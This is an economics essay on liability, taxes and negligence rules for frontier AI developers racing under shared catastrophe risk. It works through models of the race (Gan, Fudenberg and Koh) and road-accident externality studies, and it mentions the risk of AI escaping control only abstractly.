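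Holmstrom's result depends on nobody being able to observe individual effort. A regulator that can measure each developer's activity could instead charge 18 per unit and give each developer a fixed credit of 90. With 10 units each, the three developers would each pay 180 − 90 = 90, for a total of 270, which equals the expected harm. Each would still pay the full 18 for its next unit, because expanding would not change its credit.

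The credit corrects how much each developer does but not how many developers enter. A company that enters with 10 units adds 150 of expected harm but pays only 90 after the credit. Correcting both would require charging each company 150, and total payments would then exceed the total harm again. This defect may be tolerable for AI, since few companies can afford to enter a race at the frontier, and those already in it constantly decide how fast to go.

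### Who would get the surplus

It would be odd for a court to collect more than the damage, but governments do so routinely. A tax of 18 on each of the 30 units would raise 540, twice the expected harm, and tax revenue doesn't have to match the damage.

Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, argue that the surplus should generally go to the state rather than to the victims, who would be the obvious recipients in a lawsuit, because people who expect compensation have less reason to protect themselves. A hospital or bank might neglect its own defenses if it could collect more than it lost in an AI-enabled cyberattack. Most people can do little to protect themselves against an engineered virus, so the argument is weaker there. Courts could in principle collect the surplus through punitive damages, which Weil proposes for a different purpose.

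A surplus also changes what developers would gain from an agreement. Under liability by share, the three together pay exactly the harm they cause, so if they could agree on how much each does, they would choose the correct 10 units each. Cooter and Porat acknowledge this in a footnote about proportionate liability. Making each developer pay for all the harm it adds is correct when they act separately, but under that rule an agreement would lower their activity to 7.5 units each, because together they would save more than a dollar for every dollar of harm they prevented. That would be too little by the Pigouvian standard, though people who think AI companies are moving much too fast may not mind.

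A developer that could not pay even its share of the damages would lose the same amount under either rule, so the choice of rule matters mainly for charges a government collects in advance.

### What a court would have to know

A court needs a record of what each developer did to divide damages by activity, but to charge for harm added it must also know how large the risk would have been if one developer had done less or had never existed. A catastrophe gives no direct evidence of this. In the example, a court that wrongly believed risk was proportional to activity would set the charge at 9 instead of 18, and the catastrophe itself would not reveal the error.

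Lando and Schweizer show how much liability can depend on such estimates, using an example of two polluting firms that cause harm equal to the square of their total emissions. Firm A emits 15 units and firm B emits 25, so the harm is 40² = 1,600. The law allows each firm to emit 10. If A had kept to its limit, the harm would have been 1,225, so its excess emissions added 375. If A had emitted nothing, the harm would have been 625, so its whole activity added 975. Lando and Schweizer think that an American court that could measure the 625 but not the 1,225 might hold A responsible for 975. If the court could measure neither, it might treat A as a cause of the whole 1,600, which is more than four times the harm A's excess emissions added.

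Scientists can measure how pollution damage changes with concentration, but nobody can observe how often catastrophe follows from different amounts of AI development. A regulator would have to rely on models and expert judgment. A judge choosing among rival experts after a catastrophe would be in a worse position, because every expert would know the outcome. A tax has the practical advantage that, if all developers' units are equally risky, the regulator needs only one estimate, the harm from the next unit, which it can apply to everyone and revise as evidence comes in.

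### Making everyone pay for the excess

Cooter and Porat designed a rule for authorities that can measure total harm but not what each party contributed. The authority announces the total that would be best for society. If actual harm is higher, every participant pays for the entire excess, including the part that others caused. In their example, five factories discharge 600 units of pollution into a river and the target is 500. If the total stays at 600, each factory pays for all 100 excess units.

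A factory that cuts its pollution by one unit saves the full cost of that unit, so it has the correct incentive even though nobody can measure its discharge. The factories cut back until their total reaches 500, and then nobody pays anything. This resembles one of Border's payment schemes, in which team members receive bonuses if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. The threat of over-collection makes the factories cut back, and if they all respond sensibly, there is no surplus to dispose of.

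Florida has used a similar idea for phosphorus that runs off farms into the Everglades. According to Cooter and Porat, a statute set a tax of $24.89 an acre in 1996, rising in steps to as much as $35, but farmers could avoid the increases if they cut phosphorus across the whole basin by more than 25%.

Under this rule, a factory that does its part pays nothing for the pollution it still causes, so too many factories may open. Cooter and Porat suggest a separate tax on taking part, equal to the harm a participant causes when it behaves as it should. For each AI developer in the example, that tax would be 150, the same as under liability for harm added.

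The rule is harder to apply to AI than to a river. An agency can measure pollution year after year, but it can observe only whether a catastrophe happens, not how likely it was. If one causes damage of 900, a court still cannot tell whether the risk had been 30%, as it should have been, or 43%. The authority would have to set its target for something it can observe beforehand, such as the total computing power that developers use for training. But it could probably learn that total only by collecting figures from each developer, and then it could charge them individually instead.

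This rule also lets a rich developer deliberately exceed the target to impose costs on poorer rivals. If one of the three developers does an eleventh unit, expected harm rises by 18.3, and each of the three owes 18.3. Cooter and Porat recognize that a firm might drive out a competitor this way, but they do not think the danger is decisive, partly because companies that emit the same pollutant often sell different products. Leading AI developers are racing each other and sell similar products to the same customers, so the danger is much greater here than it would be among farmers or factories.

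### Negligence and the speed of development

A negligence rule can avoid both the underpayment and the surplus. Suppose the law allows each developer 10 units and makes any developer that exceeds the limit liable for the additional harm. If two developers comply and the third does an eleventh unit, the third pays for the whole increase of 18.3 under joint and several liability. The unit is worth only about 17.1 to it, so it complies too. When all three comply, none owes anything, and the victims of any catastrophe bear the loss.

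Kornhauser and Revesz also show that the developers cannot all end up above the limit. If they did, they would together pay for all the extra harm. The limit is set so that activity above it is worth less than the harm it adds, so at least one of them would be better off complying.

The way a court would divide damages among several negligent parties hardly affects whether they take care. Guttel and Leshem give an example in which two parties can prevent a harm of 100 by spending 20 each, under a rule that would make A pay 90% and B 10% if both were careless. A prefers spending 20 to paying 90, so it takes care. If B were then careless, it would be the only negligent party and would owe the full 100, so it takes care too. Golding proves that this result holds for any division, as long as a lone negligent party pays everything and the court sets the standard of care correctly.

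The result fails if each developer owes only its own share. A developer that did an eleventh unit would then pay 11/31 of the increase, or 6.5, for something worth 17.1 to it. The rest would be attributed to the two law-abiding developers, from whom the victims could collect nothing. With its rivals still at 10 units, the developer would go on to about 14. New York's rule for DES also limits each company's liability to its own share. *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Jacob and Lovat, 2016) reports that most American states have restricted joint and several liability for non-economic losses such as environmental damage. Those reforms protect companies from paying for others' wrongs, but under a negligence rule they also weaken the incentive to stay within the standard.

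Other conditions also apply. Lando and Schweizer find that companies may all remain negligent if any one company's carelessness would have caused the whole harm by itself, because each can then argue that its own carelessness made no difference. Golding finds that the method of dividing damages matters again when the companies know more than the court, as AI developers surely would.

The standard can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful. If a court mistakenly allowed 12 units instead of 10, all three developers would do 12 and the risk would be 43%, the same as under strict liability by share. In this example, negligence does better if the court sets the limit between 10 and 12 units, and worse if it allows more than 12.

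Negligence cases ordinarily depend on how carefully a company acted, not on how much of an activity it did, partly because courts often cannot measure the amount. That should be less of an obstacle with frontier AI, because the data centers used for large training runs keep records of the computing power they use. Deciding what the right amount would have been is much harder. A court would have to weigh the value of getting better medicines or cheaper software a year earlier against a small change in the probability of a disaster. It would also have to do this just after the disaster, when almost any pace of development would look reckless.

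Timing is also a problem, because a standard can guide developers only if they know it in advance, and courts usually develop standards by deciding cases. Smaller accidents might show what counts as adequate testing, but they would provide little evidence of how many training runs the world can safely sustain. Developers would have to guess what the first court to hear a catastrophe case would consider too fast.

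A legislature or regulator could set the limit instead, as it does on roads. It might cap the computing power a developer can use in a year, or require a minimum period of testing between model generations. American courts often treat breaking a safety statute as negligence, so a judge would only have to decide whether the developer had complied.

Even then, victims would have to show that the violation caused their losses. Lando and Schweizer quote an example from a leading summary of American tort law, in which a driver doing 57 miles per hour in a 50 zone hits a pedestrian. He is liable for speeding only if he would have missed her, or hurt her less, at 50. Suppose a developer does 11 units when the limit is 10, raising the risk of a catastrophe from 30% to 32%, and the catastrophe happens. The chance that obeying the limit would have prevented it is only about 6%. Under the more-likely-than-not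 test, the developer would owe nothing, and it would know this before exceeding the limit.

Proportional liability would solve this problem. If a catastrophe happened, the developer would owe 6.3% of the damages, or about 57. Since the catastrophe had a 32% chance of happening, the developer's expected cost would be 18.3, which equals the harm that the extra unit adds.

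## The case that the prize for leading outweighs liability

Some economists think a race has a second problem besides the harm that developers don't pay for, because each developer gains partly by taking business from its rivals. If the leading AI company wins a large prize, such as most of the market for automated research, some company will collect it whether the race lasts two years or six. Society gains little from having one winner instead of another, but each developer has a reason to take extra risks to win. A Pigouvian charge for the harm would leave that reason in place.

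### A prize taken from rivals

In the earlier example where risk grows with the square of total activity, a charge for harm added keeps each of the three developers at 10 units and the risk of catastrophe at 30%. If the winner also receives a prize of 300, and each extra unit raises a developer's chance of winning by two percentage points, another unit is worth 6 more to that developer, and its rivals together lose 6. Each developer then increases its activity to about 11.7 units, which raises the risk to 41%, although each still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

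A surcharge of 6 per unit would bring them back to 10. Baumann and Heine (2013), in *Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition*, worked out a similar surcharge for firms racing for a patent. In their model, a firm that develops a product faster spends more on it and has less time to find its defects, and the first to finish gets the whole market. Damages equal to the harm give a firm without rivals the right incentive. When n firms compete, courts should multiply the damages by

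1 + (n − 1)E / (εA),

where E is the profit each firm expects from the race, A is the expected harm from the product, and ε is the percentage by which the probability of harm rises when a firm increases its pace by 1%. The multiplier grows with the number of rivals because a firm that speeds up takes expected profit from each of them. Suppose three firms compete and ε is 2. Courts should double the damages if expected profit equals expected harm, and multiply them by six if profit is five times the harm. Baumann and Heine therefore recommend punitive damages in innovative industries, though they find less need for them when an agency tests products well before sale.

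Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, treated AI development as a race in which teams could finish first by skimping on safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when enough firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever human minds can), they race even though reaching it has negative expected value. The economist Li Gan set out to measure how much of a race's speed comes from harm that developers don't pay for and how much comes from the prize.

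### Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. With 50% spent on capabilities, the period lasts 18 months. With 25%, it lasts only 22 months, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each stage.

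A powerful model adds hazard every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds more. A year of safety research cuts both kinds of hazard by 64% at every later stage. Slowing down therefore gives people time to learn more about making stronger models safe before they arrive, but it also exposes the world to existing models for longer.

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At a research share of 50%, Gan sets H at 1.39, which makes the probability 75%. If all three developers took a month longer, the extra safety knowledge would lower H by about 0.108 and the extra exposure would raise it by about 0.026. The net reduction of 0.0825, or 8.25% a month, is the value of a month, V. The extra month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

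A developer that gets through the period without a catastrophe has a business worth B, and one of the three also wins a prize Π, which Gan sets at 3B. Each developer's expected payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ),

where T is the number of months it takes, r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and p is its chance of winning the prize. H is the average of the three developers' cumulative hazards, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

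A developer's chance of winning depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is, so if every developer finishes a month sooner, nobody's chances change. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

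### The hurdle for slowing down

Suppose one developer takes a month longer while its rivals keep their pace. Its expected stake is 2B (its business, worth B, plus a third of the 3B prize). Collecting its payoff a month later would cost it 0.25% of that stake. Its chance of winning the prize would also fall by about 1.7 percentage points, which would cost it another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

In return, the delay reduces the hazard. But only a third of the industry's hazard comes from this developer's models, so if it alone takes a month longer, the hazard falls by V/3. It will wait only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. For N developers, with π as the prize's share of the industry's total value, the condition is

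V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month.

A common rule would make all three developers slow down together, so the hazard would fall by the full V and none of them would fall behind in the race for the prize. Waiting another month would then benefit the industry whenever V was at least r, or 0.25%, compared with a threshold 33 times as high in the race.

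More competitors raise the hurdle further, since each developer accounts for less of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's calibration, the hurdle is 5% for two developers, 8.25% for three and 10.6% for four. The research shares are 11%, 50% and 95% respectively, and 95% is the maximum possible with 5% going to safety.

### Removing one fault at a time

Gan attributes 0.25 points of the 8.25% hurdle to discounting, 0.5 to unpaid harm and 7.5 to the prize. But unpaid harm adds more than 0.5 points, because it also triples the effect of the prize. A month's lead is worth only 2.5% of a developer's stake, yet V has to be 7.5% to make up for losing it, because two thirds of the benefit of waiting goes to rivals whose stakes the developer does not count. If the developer did count them, the whole hurdle would fall by two thirds, to 2.75%.

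Gan solved the model with each fault removed separately. The 37 months in the table come from applying the model's formula for arrival dates to a research share of 3.1%.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Research (% of computing power) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both faults | 8.25 | 50 | 18 | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard its research adds; prize remains | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33% |
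| Prize no longer depends on speed; unpaid harm remains | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6% |

Removing the prize alone cuts the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule, which is the basis for Gan's finding that the prize explains over 90% of the gap. That figure is right for a government that could abolish the prize, but liability would leave the prize in place. When each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds, research falls from 50% to 3.1% of computing power and the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Correcting unpaid harm first therefore closes 42 of the 69 points, and the prize accounts for the remaining 27. If we average the prize's share when it is removed first and when it is removed second, it accounts for 65% of the gap.

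A 33% risk is still more than five times the risk under a common rule, so the prize would matter a great deal even if liability made developers count the whole loss to the industry.

The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. In another version of the model, racing at full speed carries a 25% risk, and the hurdle in the race is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Developers again choose a research share of 3.1% if they count all the hazard they add, and 5.2% if the prize is removed instead. Based on Gan's percentages, the risk would fall to about 8% if they count the hazard and 10% if the prize is removed, compared with 4% under a common rule. Averaged over the two orders, the prize explains 44% of the gap and unpaid harm the other 56%.

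### How far to trust the numbers

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It assumed three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk that regulation could cut to about 40%, all "for the sake of example".

Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, which is the effect κ represents. Gan instead assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, and chose the κ that produces this result. The prize's estimated effect is therefore whatever speed discounting and unpaid harm don't explain. When the risk is 25%, discounting and unpaid harm explain much more of the speed, and the κ required is so small that a year's lead improves a developer's odds by only about 12%. When the risk is below about 12%, those two factors alone would make developers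 go faster than Gan assumed.

The developers in the model also know the true risk. Real ones may race because they believe a catastrophe is unlikely, and this way of choosing κ would count their optimism as an effect of the prize. Optimistic developers would not expect to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to slow them. A tax based on a regulator's estimate of the risk would not depend on what they believed.

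Because Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, developers can reduce the hazard only by slowing down. Liability would also give real companies a reason to spend more on safety, so the model may understate liability's effect. But more safety spending would not make up for racing. When Gan requires every developer to devote 25% of computing power to safety, racing developers raise their research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. A negligence standard that covered testing but ignored speed could also leave much of the risk in place.

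Another simplification is that each developer picks its speed once and never reacts to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time. A catastrophe, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, at least one firm would do better by abandoning the race, so the only stable pattern of the two studied is for the leader to hold back while safety research catches up. At intermediate hazard levels, either pattern is possible.

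Both firms would do better keeping pace with safety research than racing each other once the hazard exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If their profits grew 10% a year when both raced and 5% when both kept pace with safety research, the hazard would have to exceed about 5% a year. Even then, each firm might try to get ahead, especially if it can hide its progress until its rival is too far behind to respond quickly.

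Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of society's losses. If liability moved an industry out of the range where racing is an equilibrium, it could therefore change the pace by much more than Gan's calculations suggest. Fudenberg and Koh's result also weakens the claim that a valuable lead always outweighs the fear of a shared catastrophe.

### How large a charge would offset the prize

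In Gan's model, a developer loses only its own stake in a catastrophe. The model omits losses to the public, even from the calculation of the best common rule. If developers had to pay for those losses, they would have a much stronger reason to slow down.

Suppose each developer weighed the hazard from its own research m times as heavily as it does now. Its benefit from waiting a month would be mV/3 instead of V/3, and its hurdle would be 8.25%/m. Lowering that to the common-rule hurdle of 0.25% would require m = 33. A developer that counted its rivals' stakes as well as its own would have m = 3, so the required weight is 11 times what Gan treats as the full amount. If the risk at full speed were 25%, m would need to be only about 7.

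A developer already stands to lose its stake, so a weight of 33 requires damages of about 32 times that stake, or $32 trillion for a developer with a stake of $1 trillion. The harm to the public could easily be that large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 a person, which implies $10 million per life. At that value, a catastrophe that killed 3.2 million people would do $32 trillion of harm. The AI takeover in the AI Futures Project's example could kill far more.

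Such damages would also deter a sudden sprint. If one developer returned to a 50% research share while its rivals kept to the common-rule pace, it would finish 51 months ahead and win the prize about 96% of the time, nearly doubling its stake. But it would have more than a one-in-three chance of owing 32 times the stake.

Ordinary damages, without punitive damages, could therefore slow developers to the pace of Gan's common rule. The prize would still distort their choices, because greater harm to the public also makes the best pace slower. If developers pay for the whole loss, including their rivals' stakes, the prize keeps their hurdle at 11 times the correct one, however large the loss is. But with damages this large, the distortion means that developers take less than six years over a transition that should take longer. The model also leaves out the public's benefit from getting better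 AI sooner, which would favor a faster pace.

Much smaller charges would still help. The pace depends only on the hurdle, so Gan's results for other cases also show the effect of smaller charges. If m were 1.65, three developers would have the same 5% hurdle as two do now, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53%. If m were 11, the hurdle would be 0.75% and the risk 12%, the same as with no prize for speed. That would require damages of about ten times the stake, less than a third of the damages needed to reach the common-rule pace.

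### What a developer could pay

In the model, a catastrophe destroys the developer's entire stake, so a company with no other assets would have nothing left to pay damages with. Collecting the money would therefore be very hard, though the model does not show that liability must fail.

Liability would matter more to a company if it also had a profitable search engine or cloud business that survived the catastrophe. If all three developers had other assets worth 65% of their AI stakes, and courts could seize them, m would be about 1.65 and the risk would fall to roughly 53%. But a startup would have little to lose beyond its AI stake, so the same law would restrain it less than an established technology company.

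A regulator could instead require a developer to post a deposit before going ahead. Under the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin. Tan concedes that no company or government could post that much, though a smaller deposit would still help.

A tax equal to the expected damages would be far cheaper than a deposit. At the common-rule pace, each developer has about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so damages of 32 times its stake have an expected cost of about 0.6 of the stake, which it could pay and still expect to make a profit. If it raced with the others at a 50% research share, its chance of causing a catastrophe would be about 25% and the tax would be eight times its stake, so it would be certain to lose money. Even the smaller tax would be hard to finance, because developers in the model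 receive nothing until the end of the takeoff period and would have to borrow against a business they might never have.

Reducing the prize would reduce the charge needed to offset it. If a month's lead improved a developer's odds half as much, the required m would fall from 33 to 18. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) suggests that developers could agree to share the winnings. Gan also considers a case in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would advance the whole industry, so all of them would choose the common-rule pace without any charge. Actual companies would publish late, keep some findings secret and worry about foreign rivals. The model also covers only the hazard from AI systems escaping human control, so it leaves out the danger that published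 findings would help people who want to cause a catastrophe.

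## Whether developers' risks simply add up

A developer's share of the liability matches the harm it adds only if total risk is proportional to activity. Whether AI risk is proportional in this way depends on how developers' risks combine.

### Independent risks

Thirty training runs that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe have a total risk of 30% only if no two of them could both cause one. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 30 go well is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the total risk is about 26%. Adding the risks gives a figure four points higher because it counts more than once the cases in which two or more runs would each have caused a catastrophe. If a catastrophe can happen only once, a second cause adds no damage.

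If the risks are independent, the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the developers' total hazard. One more unit of hazard does harm only if nothing else would have caused the catastrophe, so the marginal risk, as a fraction of the damages, is e^(−X). Under the formula for responsive shares, each of three equal developers pays two thirds of the average risk per unit, P/X, plus one third of the marginal risk for each unit of hazard it adds.

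Suppose the total risk is 5%. Then X = −ln 0.95 = 0.0513, the average risk is 0.05/0.0513 = 0.975 and the marginal risk is 0.95. Each developer pays

2/3 × 0.975 + 1/3 × 0.95 = 0.967

for a unit that adds 0.95. That is about 2% too much, which is far smaller than any error a court would make in estimating the risk itself.

At a total risk of 75%, the AI Futures Project's figure for a full-speed race, X = ln 4 = 1.386. The average risk is 0.75/1.386 = 0.541 and the marginal risk is 0.25, so each developer pays

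2/3 × 0.541 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.444.

The charge is now 78% too high because a developer that adds hazard makes its own system more likely to cause the catastrophe before a rival's does. Each unit of hazard it adds raises its own expected bill by 0.44 of the damages and lowers its rivals' expected bills by a total of 0.19.

Better tracing would not correct this. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer pays for the whole catastrophe its system causes, even if a rival's system would have caused one a month later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives an example, using the same takeoff model as Gan for a leading country and a follower. The risk of catastrophe is 75% if only the leader runs a program and 80% if the follower races too. Of those 80 points, the paper attributes 67 to catastrophes caused by the leader's AI and 13 to catastrophes caused by the follower's. With perfect tracing,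 the follower's expected payment would therefore be 13% of the damages from a catastrophe, though its program adds only five points of risk.

When risks are this large, overcharging can work better than the correct marginal charge. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $900 billion, and each of the three developers' work is worth $170 billion. At a 75% risk, they produce $510 billion of value and $675 billion of expected harm, and any smaller group of them would also produce more expected harm than value. But if one developer withdrew, the risk would fall only to about 60%, which would reduce expected harm by $132 billion. If each developer were charged that amount for the harm it adds, all three would stay, because their work is worth more to them than the charge. Under liability by share, each would owe $225 billion, so it would be better off leaving.

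### Failures with a common cause

Small risks can also overlap if the developers would fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the three has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, half from its own mistakes and half from a possible flaw in a shared safety method that would make all three fail at once. The total risk is about 2%, not 3%. A developer that withdrew would avoid a third of the expected bill, or 0.67% of the damages, but would lower the risk by only 0.5 percentage points, so its charge is a third too high.

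There is some evidence that different companies' models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning may be responsible. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that such findings depend on the baseline. Two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure by checking whether two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

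Jo's objection matters less for liability than for claims that AI companies copy one another. If every developer fails to control a very capable model simply because the problem is hard, their risks overlap just as much as if they had shared a faulty method. A bigger limitation is that forecasting errors may be weak evidence about failures of control.

Some risks may overlap less than independent ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several separate catastrophic risks, and that some may be anti-correlated. For example, if a takeover by misaligned AI turns out to be unrealistic, catastrophic misuse might be more likely. If one developer's models were dangerous mainly because they might escape control, and another's mainly because criminals might use them, their risks would rarely coincide and would come closer to adding up.

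### When only the leader adds risk

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that risk depends only on the most advanced firm. Disaster strikes as if technology had crossed an unknown threshold, so a firm adds no risk by repeating what the leader has already done safely.

Suppose three developers have reached capability levels of 12, 10 and 8, and the risk of catastrophe is 2.5 percentage points for each level the leader has reached, or 30%. The leader's next step adds 22.5 of expected harm. If the law divides the total expected harm among developers in proportion to their capability levels, the leader pays only 14.4 for that step. The company in last place pays 6.6 for a step towards catching up, even though that step adds no harm.

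That conclusion assumes the leader's behavior doesn't change. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's progress can increase a firm's incentive to advance, so a company catching up might raise the risk by making the leader hurry. Neither a share of activity nor a marginal charge that assumes rivals' behavior doesn't change is designed to measure that effect.

### When speed outruns safety work

Risk may also grow faster than activity if developers outpace safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of cooperation, the danger begins only once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. A similar threshold for total activity would make liability by share too lenient. Suppose safety work can keep up with 20 training runs, and each run beyond that adds three percentage points of risk. Thirty runs would again create a 30% risk. If one of three equal developers then added another run, expected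 harm would rise by 27, but that developer would pay only 15 more.

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spending more on speed leaves less for safety, and dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed. These sources make it plausible that risk grows faster than proportionally, but they don't measure how much faster.

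Three equal developers each pay at least a third of the harm they add, however steeply the risk rises, because each always bears a third of any increase. Overlap between their risks raises what each pays relative to the harm it adds. The table shows what each would pay for a little more activity, as a percentage of the harm it adds, if the hazard grew in proportion to total activity or to its square.

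| Total risk | Hazard proportional to activity | Hazard grows with the square of activity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 102% | 68% |
| 30% | 113% | 73% |
| 75% | 178% | 105% |

At a 75% risk, the overlap slightly outweighs the effect of the faster growth. So someone who thinks the danger is small but accelerating has more reason to object to liability by share than someone who thinks catastrophe is likely.

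The answer also depends on what the law counts as activity. In one of Gan's cases, a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months. Developers then cut research from 50% to 7.7% of their computing power, the period lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 47%. Cumulative hazard therefore falls by 54%, while research's share of computing power falls by 85% and average speed by 40%. Leaving overlap aside, a charge shared out in proportion to research computing power would be too high for changes of this size, and one shared out in proportion to speed would be too low.

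### What road accidents show

Economists have measured how risks combine on roads. In *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* (1968), the economist William Vickrey observed that a collision between two cars would usually not have happened if either driver had taken the train. The whole cost of the accident is therefore part of the marginal cost of each trip. Vickrey concluded that each driver should pay all of it, whoever was at fault, even though the accident would then be "paid for" twice.

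He recognized several exceptions. A reckless driver or a car with bad brakes may be "an accident looking for a place to happen", in which case removing one victim just means that someone else is hit. Heavy traffic makes people drive more carefully, and when it slows to a crawl, fatal accidents become almost impossible. Some accidents involve only one car, although the driver may have swerved to avoid another car that escaped unharmed.

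To see which effects mattered more, Vickrey used records from California freeways for 1960 to 1962. Four-lane stretches with 21,500 to 31,600 vehicles a day had 1.18 accidents per million vehicle-miles, and those with 31,600 to 46,500 had 1.45. Comparing the two groups gives a marginal rate of 1.98 accidents per million additional vehicle-miles. Overall, the marginal rate was 1.46 times the average rate on four-lane freeways, 1.51 times on six-lane freeways and 1.60 times on eight-lane freeways.

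Comparing different roads can mislead, because engineers may build busy roads to be safer. In *The Accident Externality from Driving*, Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006) instead studied how accident costs changed within each American state as its traffic changed. According to a December 2005 draft, they used insurers' costs and premiums from 1987 to 1995 and defined traffic density as vehicle-miles driven per mile of lane. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as weather, alcohol consumption, hospital costs and the number of young men. Because mileage figures contain errors, they used the numbers of registered vehicles and licensed drivers to estimate density more reliably. This correction roughly tripled the estimated effect of density on accident costs in their linear model.

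The table gives their estimates of how much one more typical driver raises other people's insurance costs each year, in 1996 dollars, with standard errors after the ± sign. The linear model assumes cost per vehicle rises steadily with density. The per-mile model lets the effect change with density and corrects for differences in how far people drive.

| State | Linear model | Per-mile model |
|---|---|---|
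| North Dakota | $110 ± 52 | $10 ± 41 |
| Kentucky | $561 ± 266 | $581 ± 302 |
| California | $1,725 ± 817 | $3,239 ± 1,068 |
| New Jersey | $1,619 ± 767 | $3,250 ± 1,065 |
| Hawaii | $1,831 ± 867 | $3,933 ± 1,287 |

The average Californian paid $744 for collision and liability insurance, so most of the cost of an additional driver fell on others. A 1% increase in driving in California raised insurers' costs by about 3.3% in the linear model and 5.4% in the per-mile model. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic thought effects this large were reasonable because the average crash involved nearly three drivers. The published article reports the same California range of $1,725 to $3,239. The journal printed an erratum in 2007.

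A later study, *Traffic congestion and accident externality*, applied the method to Japan and estimated $248 to $802 per driver in Kyoto, where traffic is about as dense as in California. The gap with California was much smaller per mile, since Americans drive farther. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### How far the comparison goes

Vickrey's reasoning applies to AI whenever a catastrophe requires systems from two developers, such as a cyberattack that neither company's model could have carried out alone. A developer may also make accidents between others more likely. *The Accident Externality from Trucking*, by Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Chu, found that each additional truck on the road raises the risk of collisions between cars at a higher rate than it raises the risk of truck accidents. It attributes 2% of all car-on-car collisions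 to trucks. A court dividing the damages from such a collision would consider only the two drivers, not the truck. It would likewise overlook a developer whose pace had led its rivals to cut their testing short.

But an AI system that escapes its developer's control is more like a car that runs off an empty road. This kind of accident doesn't require a second party, so collisions between cars give no reason to expect that such risks grow faster than activity. They would do so only if developers moved too fast to leave enough time for safety work, and road data don't show whether that happens.

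The number of parties also matters, and liability by share would work better among a few large AI developers than it does among California's millions of drivers. If a 1% increase in driving raises costs by 3.3%, the average cost is 30% of the marginal cost, and each driver pays almost exactly the average. If the combined risk from three equal developers grew in the same way, each would pay 54% of the harm it adds, because each bears a third of any increase.

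Road accidents also differ from catastrophes in that a state has many every year, and one crash rarely prevents the next. Roads therefore have little of the overlap that makes liability by share too strict when catastrophe risk is high.

### What would settle the question for AI

Researchers could give every developer's models the same safety tests and record which models fail together. Investigators could record how many serious incidents involved more than one company's systems, as traffic statistics do for collisions. It would also help to know how much danger a month of safety research removes, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) observes that nobody has measured this.

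Edlin and Karaca-Mandic could compare 50 states whose traffic grew at different rates. A similar study of AI developers would be much harder. They share one world and, to a large extent, one body of published research, so there is no separate, slower-moving industry to compare them with.

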